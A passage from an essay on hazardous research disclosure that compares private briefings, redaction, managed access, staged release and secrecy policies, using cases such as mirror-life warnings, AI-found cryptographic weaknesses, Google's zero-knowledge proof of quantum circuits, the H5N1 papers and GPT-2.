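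Zhu objects much more to limits on basic research than to the publication of the warning. He thinks a ban on creating anything that could endanger human health or the environment should be uncontroversial, and that early public discussion can be constructive. The warning itself supports continued work on individual mirror-image molecules. The disagreement is over research that falls between making useful molecules and making a living cell.

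If Zhu is right about the distance, the warning was less urgent than it looked, and also less dangerous, because almost nobody could have acted on it. He proposes waiting until someone assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts, and using that as a checkpoint for new rules. A mirror version would be much harder to make, so he expects governments would still have time to act. The synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, first author of the *Science* article, disagrees in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*: "If we wait for this, it will already be too late."

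The checkpoint would work only if the gap between an ordinary cell and a mirror one were longer than governments need to agree on rules. Nobody knows how long the gap would be, but international agreements often take a decade or more. By the checkpoint, careers, companies and research grants would also depend on continuing. These are good reasons to warn early but weaker reasons to restrict research early. Zhu's concern about medicines is also legitimate, and the simple estimate omits it.

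In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, Cara (2026) put the title question to a group of experts. One replied "Not at all", because nobody had come close to making mirror life.

### What followed

Researchers responded first. After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. A few months later, the two authors wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped.

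The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large charities announced that they would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that Britain's public research funder only added the subject to its guidance on research that someone could misuse.

In March 2026 the UN advisers recommended that international guardrails be in place well before mirror life becomes possible. The United States Government (2026) went further in a policy dated 20 July, which bars federal funding for several kinds of dangerous biological research, including the "creation of mirror organisms", listed in a footnote. Officials planned to implement the policy in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.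 The policy does not ban privately funded work, and doing so would need further legal action. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, adds that no government had yet outlawed such research and that some scientists thought a ban premature.

There is little sign of new interest from states. In July 2026 Ireland reported that no research group was known to be working on a mirror organism. In October, Андреев (2026) wrote in *Слишком опасно. Ученые бьют тревогу из-за новой формы жизни*, published by the Russian state news agency, that some groups were working towards mirror life. The article ran under the headline claim that a total ban would only do harm. He names no such group, and the Chinese work he describes concerns molecules rather than organisms. An article against a ban is very weak evidence of a weapons programme, since Zhu and other civilian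 scientists also oppose broad restrictions.

### How much of this did the warning cause?

The absence of any known project in July 2026 is the least informative of these facts. A mirror organism was at least a decade away, so nobody would have made one by then even without the warning. But without it, a few laboratories would probably still have had the long-term goal of making one, as they did in 2019.

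Some of the scientists who gave up that goal did so before the article came out. Adamala, who had shared the National Science Foundation's first grant for the work, changed her mind during the private inquiry, and Glass was worried by early 2024. They gave up the goal because of the investigation, not its publication. Publication matters more for people the group would never have thought to contact, such as a student choosing a subject or the head of a small foundation.

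The charities' promises are easier to connect to the warning, because its authors had asked for them and no accident or rival discovery intervened. It is harder to say how much money the promises redirected. A foundation that never intended to pay for mirror bacteria gives up nothing by ruling them out. Earlier grants with that aim came from public agencies, so a cancelled or rejected application there would be much better evidence of redirected money.

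The official responses had more than one cause. The authors had briefed the United Nations before they published, so its advisers might have taken up the subject even without publication. The American policy carries out a 2025 presidential order on dangerous research, which grew out of a much older argument about laboratory accidents that intensified after the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States would have issued a similar policy without the warning, but that policy probably would not have mentioned mirror organisms. Several of the conferences and reports since 2024 also have a common source. The US National Academies, for example, held a workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that some of the warning's authors helped to found. Counting each conference or report as independent evidence of concern would exaggerate how widely that concern had spread.

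On balance, the warning about mirror bacteria probably steered research away from building them. The private briefings helped, as did the fact that the people best able to build the bacteria were among those who raised the alarm. AI companies, by contrast, have continued to build what they warn about.

The warning about mirror life seems to have done little harm so far, and its limited reach may be one reason. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) found in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that few people outside specialist circles had heard of the danger, and they want governments to explain it more widely. That would attract more people who could help defend against it, but also more readers with other aims.

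Eighteen months or two years is also too short to rule out a secret programme. The Soviet expansion of the early 1970s did not become public until 1989 at the earliest. If a government took an interest in mirror bacteria because of the 2024 warning, the public might not find out until the 2040s.

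## Choosing how much to publish and to whom

An author who decides to warn people still has to choose what to release, when, and to whom. Ovadya and Whittlestone treat these as separate choices. The table lists six common options, from least to most open. Authors often combine them, for example by briefing defenders privately and publishing later.

| Option | What speaks for it | How it fails | How the failure shows |
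|---|---|---|---|
| Private briefing | The people who can act learn of the danger, and few others do | They do nothing, or use the information themselves | No repair or budget by the agreed date |
| Statement that a danger exists | Many people can prepare without learning the method | Readers guess at the rest, panic or shrug | Rumours, conflicting advice, rivals who find the same thing |
| Redacted report | Readers can check most of the argument | The cuts remove what defenders need, or outsiders can fill them in | Defenders ask for the missing parts, or someone reconstructs them |
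| Managed access | Vetted defenders get everything | The vetting excludes people who need the material, or an approved reader leaks it | Long waits, unexplained refusals, restricted files in public |
| Delayed release | Defenders gain time | Someone else publishes first, or nobody uses the time | A replication, or no new defence by the release date |
| Full publication | Anyone can check the work and build defences on it | Attackers respond faster than defenders | Attacks or projects that copy specific details |

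### Briefing a government in private

In 2026, while testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered weaknesses in part of the cryptography that secures the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies wrote that they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). A private briefing suited the problem because the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, which no vendor can patch. The owners of affected systems have to move to different algorithms, which can take years.

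The government was also an awkward recipient because the NSA, which protects American systems, also breaks into foreign ones and could use the same weaknesses. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) asks whether the agency already knew about them, which only people with access to classified information can answer. Soghoian also cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography. The agency had reportedly proposed that any future work require security clearances and give it a "first look" at the findings. If the report is correct, the briefing helped the government gain control over who could study the problem.

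An author can reduce this risk by briefing several bodies with different interests, as the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria did, and by agreeing on a date to say more in public.

### Announcing a danger without the details

On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They did not name the algorithms and said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also urged the operators of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Its guidance told them to find and remove several older encryption methods.

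Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the list of algorithms the NSA had flagged that the secret discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. According to Soghoian, the head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that both main kinds of public-key encryption were affected, while a former NSA official said people were reading too much into the advisories. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Two days later the companies confirmed that they had found real weaknesses, again without naming the algorithms.

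Soghoian worries that panic will lead organisations to rush upgrades and accidentally take down important systems. Soghoian believes the experts who could calm people have promised to stay silent.

The announcement was still useful because defenders could act without knowing the flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI moved the migration of their own systems up from several years away to the first half of 2027. But foreign codebreakers also learned from the announcement that AI can find such weaknesses, and they may now have a clue about where to look. It is too early to know whether any of them have changed their plans.

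Anthropic had published a different set of results openly on 30 November, after sharing them with outside cryptographers and the government. These concerned lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Because outside cryptographers could read the papers, they were able to judge within days that the work was interesting but no threat to cryptography in use.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agencies. Anthropic's lattice attack requires a large quantum computer, which nobody has, so publishing it gave attackers nothing they could use immediately. The secret weaknesses, by contrast, may affect systems people rely on today. Still, the agencies could probably have named the affected families of algorithms and said whether an attack needs a quantum computer. System owners need those facts to decide what to replace first, and skilled readers were already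 guessing them.

### Proving a secret without revealing it

Readers of an announcement without evidence have to trust whoever makes it. Google's quantum computing researchers tried to solve this problem in March 2026. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) reports that a future quantum computer could break the cryptography behind Bitcoin with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the basic units of such a machine), about a twentieth of the previous estimate. The researchers withheld the circuits (the exact sequences of operations) and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why.

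Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains the idea with a program that adds two secret numbers. The proof shows that the program ran correctly and produced 5, but a reader cannot tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. In Google's version, the secret is the circuit:

1. Google published a program that takes a circuit as its input, tests whether it correctly performs the most expensive step of the attack, and counts the qubits and operations it uses.
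2. The program generates 9,024 test inputs from the circuit itself. Changing the circuit changes the tests, so Google could not choose easy ones.
3. Google ran the program on its secret circuit, and other software converted the record of that run into a short proof that the circuit had passed.
4. Anyone can check the proof. They learn upper limits on the circuit's size, but not its design.

If a circuit gave wrong answers for 1% of inputs, its chance of passing every test would be 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰. Google could not realistically have found such a circuit that passed, no matter how many it tried.

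*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) gives the reasons for this approach. People who overestimate how large a quantum computer an attack needs may put off replacing their cryptography, so the estimate had to be public and credible. But defenders can start replacing their cryptography without the circuit. The paper acknowledges that the proof reveals two unsurprising facts about the general method.

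The proof was only as reliable as the program that checked it. Trail of Bits, a security firm, found mistakes in that program and forged a proof that it had a circuit better than Google's on every measure. Google fixed the program, and its scientific claims stood.

The secret lasted two months. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) congratulates André Schrottenloher, a researcher in Rennes, on publishing circuits that need similar computing resources. Gidney, who had found Google's improvement, had expected someone to do this within the year because an earlier Google paper on another subject had explained the key technique. This is an example of what Ovadya and Whittlestone call the composition problem, in which two pieces of research that seem harmless separately can be combined into something dangerous. An author who cuts a method from one paper therefore has to check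 what earlier papers already reveal.

Gidney also thinks the secrecy drew attention to a tiny field, and that the announcement could help others just by showing that the result was possible. The best evidence is a public contest to design better circuits, which Gidney describes as a direct consequence of Google's paper. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) apparently describes the same contest. By 26 July, more than 100 people working with AI agents had produced a circuit that scored over 50% below Google's on a measure of the resources required, although the two are not exactly comparable. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both papers.

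The contest is an unusually clear example of steering, because an insider connected it to the document within months. Schrottenloher's result is weaker evidence, because he had already co-written the design with the fewest logical qubits (error-corrected units made from many physical ones) and might have matched Google without the announcement.

Gidney concludes, "We should just publish openly." That is good advice when many people could reproduce a result and the machine it requires does not yet exist. It is less convincing for an attack that works on ordinary computers, because even two extra months could help defenders.

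### Redaction and the bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers on the bird flu virus H5N1 to *Science* and *Nature*. Each of their teams had produced a version that could spread between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended for the first time that journals publish a study's conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work.

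The board wanted the full papers to go to health officials and scientists who had a good reason to see them, but nobody had a system for deciding who qualified and sending them the missing parts. Export rules and freedom-of-information laws made one harder to set up. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his revised paper to *Science*. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because they saw no practical way to share a restricted version.

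At the end of March the board reversed its advice. Its members voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The sharing problem was one reason. The board also thought the revised papers were less immediately useful to someone planning harm than it had feared, and it had heard new evidence that the findings could help laboratories watch for dangerous strains. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

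The redaction would have come too late to hide the idea, because Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. The argument over the cuts then brought two specialist papers worldwide news coverage. Redaction might still have limited the data hazard, but the board's request for it probably increased the attention hazard.

Redaction works best when defenders don't need the redacted material. If they do, the author needs a way to get it to them before cutting it.

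### Managed access and DNA screening

Microsoft's scientists had such a system when they published a study of DNA screening in *Science* in October 2025. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check for dangerous sequences, and in 2023 the team found that some sequences designed with AI could get past it. They worked confidentially with suppliers and screening experts on a fix before publishing. The fix reduced the gaps in screening but did not close them completely, so some of the data could still help someone evade it.

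The paper describes the problem and the fix, but researchers who want the sensitive data and code have to apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit that checks who they are and why they need the material. The nonprofit sorts the material into tiers by hazard, and successful applicants sign an agreement on its use. Microsoft helped pay for the service. The plan allows wider release if the danger passes.

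The H5N1 board had no such service. Running one costs money, and someone has to do it for years. Ovadya and Whittlestone note that without one, researchers often try to vet applicants with improvised web searches. That tends to favour people from famous universities, although a screening laboratory in a poorer country may need the data more. Leaks are also hard to reverse, since an approved reader can copy a file in seconds. The operator should publish how many people apply, how many it turns away and how long they wait, so that outsiders can tell whether the scheme reaches defenders.

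### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI tried a delayed release with GPT-2. In February 2019 it published a paper and the smallest of four versions, about a twelfth the size of the largest. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes this approach as staged release, in which a developer starts with a smaller model and releases larger ones only if it sees no meaningful misuse.

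OpenAI's warning about misuse attracted far more attention than the small model would have on its own, and many newspapers reported that the company had built an AI too dangerous to release. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) write in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that some researchers supported the decision to withhold the full model, while others thought it was futile or a way to create hype.

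At least two teams tried to copy the model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had built a version and would release it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI, arguing that researchers should be able to withhold work without others undoing their decision. The Brown University students who wanted to show that withholding was futile released their version in August, after using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI's caution had therefore led others to put a little effort into building the model it was withholding, and its exclusive hold on a model of that size lasted six months.

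By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That could mean the delay worked, GPT-2 was never very dangerous, or nobody had noticed the misuse. OpenAI used the time to work with outside researchers on possible misuse and on detecting machine-written text, which is a better argument for the delay than the lack of incidents.

Ovadya and Whittlestone list several ways to end a publication delay, including a fixed date, a review every few months, and an outside event such as a replication. Choosing one in advance makes it harder for a developer to keep extending the delay for commercial reasons. It also gives critics less reason to suspect that the delay is a publicity stunt.

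### Laboratories that keep research secret by default

Some groups adopt a general rule to avoid arguing about each paper. In November 2018 Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), announced that most of its new research would stay internal unless staff explicitly decided to release it. He feared that insights into how to make AI safe might also make it more powerful. He also thought researchers would think more freely if they did not have to consider whether each idea was safe to publish.

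In July 2022, Conjecture, an AI company Leahy co-founded that year, published a policy that sorts projects into public, private and secret. Staff share secret work only with named individuals, and the company records who has access to each restricted project. The policy is more flexible than MIRI's rule and makes leaks easier to trace. Schuett and colleagues expected most AI companies to have similar, unpublished policies.

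*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an online essay apparently by Conjecture staff, makes a related case against contributing to public progress in AI. It argues that a small advance can have large effects later because progress compounds. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to reason in steps. According to the essay, a small circle of users knew the technique for a few years, and AI companies began training models to use it only after it became widely known.

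A commenter replied that compounding makes no difference if progress is exponential. Suppose AI's capability doubles every year and a publication raises it by 10% today. The field then reaches a dangerous level about seven weeks sooner (log₂(1.1) ≈ 0.14 years), whether that level was two years away or twenty. The commenter is right about that model, but a publication could do more harm if it also made growth faster, for example by attracting investors.

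The commenters also objected that hiding what AI can do may lead to more sudden jumps later, when people discover abilities existing models already had. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes the same argument about training on human feedback in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which the essay quotes.

Secrecy by default makes mistakes harder to find. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, wrote in 2021 that staff there were told not even to ask each other what they were working on, in case it was secret. MIRI reported at the end of 2020 that its new line of research had largely failed. Outside critics might have found the problems sooner. Donors and job applicants also had little to judge the work by.

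A company with products to sell can also use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep a profitable discovery from its competitors. Whittlestone and Ovadya think established procedures and outside institutions could make that excuse harder to use. A secret-by-default rule doesn't suit an author who wants to warn people, but such an author could usefully label individual findings, as Conjecture labels projects.

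### A procedure for authors

Suppose a research institute has written a report on AI that searches the control software of electricity grids for flaws. This example is invented, including the report's tests and figures.

The authors should first name the likely readers and what each could do with the report. Grid operators could repair their software, equipment makers could test their products, and legislators could pay for both. Military planners, AI companies and criminals may read it too. The most worrying reader is probably a planner in a country with capable engineers but no cyber programme, since the leading cyber powers will already have thought of the idea.

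Next, they should mark each sentence that would help someone build the system but not defend against it. They should also look for claims that the capability is cheap or would give its owner a decisive advantage. An enthusiast would use these claims to persuade a superior to fund it, and defenders can often do without them.

| Draft | Edited version |
|---|---|
| The first state to automate this could black out a rival at will and win any crisis. | A hostile state could use AI to search grid software for flaws, so operators should practise running substations by hand. |
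| Five engineers could build such a system in six months for under $2 million. | Operators should not assume that only the largest states could do this. |
| The model found flaws in 14 of 20 products once testers had connected it to a grid simulator and let it learn from failed attempts. | The model found flaws in 14 of 20 products. Their makers have the details, and grid operators can apply for the test methods. |

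The first edit replaces a military promise with something operators can do. If legislators need to know how serious the danger is, the paper can include an estimate of what a blackout would cost the public. That cost is a reason to pay for protection.

The second edit removes a budget that an official could copy into a proposal. Operators still learn that they may face many kinds of attacker. Legislators deciding whether a law should cover small companies may need the figure, which the authors can give them privately.

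The third edit is a compromise. The authors keep the score of 14 out of 20, even though it shows that the capability is possible, because few operators would spend money guarding against a danger that nobody had demonstrated. They remove the test setup because it would save a builder time. Other researchers then cannot check the result from the report alone, so the authors offer managed access.

These edits should not make the report misleading. Authors who believe the system would be cheap must not imply that it would be expensive.

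The authors then need reviewers who did not write the report. One should work in grid security and say whether the cuts removed anything operators need. Another should try to reconstruct the missing parts from the institute's earlier papers, as Schrottenloher did with Google's. A third should doubt that the danger is real, since an exaggerated warning can also mislead. The reviewers need the power to delay publication. Schuett and colleagues report that nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes tasers, resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board.

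Defenders should hear about the flaws before the public does. The authors could tell the makers of the 14 products first, agree on a publication date with them, and brief grid operators once repairs are ready. In case the news leaks, they should also prepare a short public statement that lists the affected products and what owners should do.

Before anyone outside the institute sees a draft, the authors should write a dated note listing the programmes, budgets and job advertisements they already know about, and leave a copy with someone independent, so that nobody later mistakes old work for a response to the report. They should add to the note each outside reader's name and the date that person received a draft.

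The note should also set out what would count as evidence of steering. A new military programme that cited the report or copied its unusual categories would be strong evidence, especially if earlier plans had not mentioned the subject. A budget request made before the first draft went out would be evidence against steering. For comparison, the authors could track spending on a similar capability that the report leaves out, such as AI that searches railway signalling software. If spending on both rose equally, the report probably had little effect.
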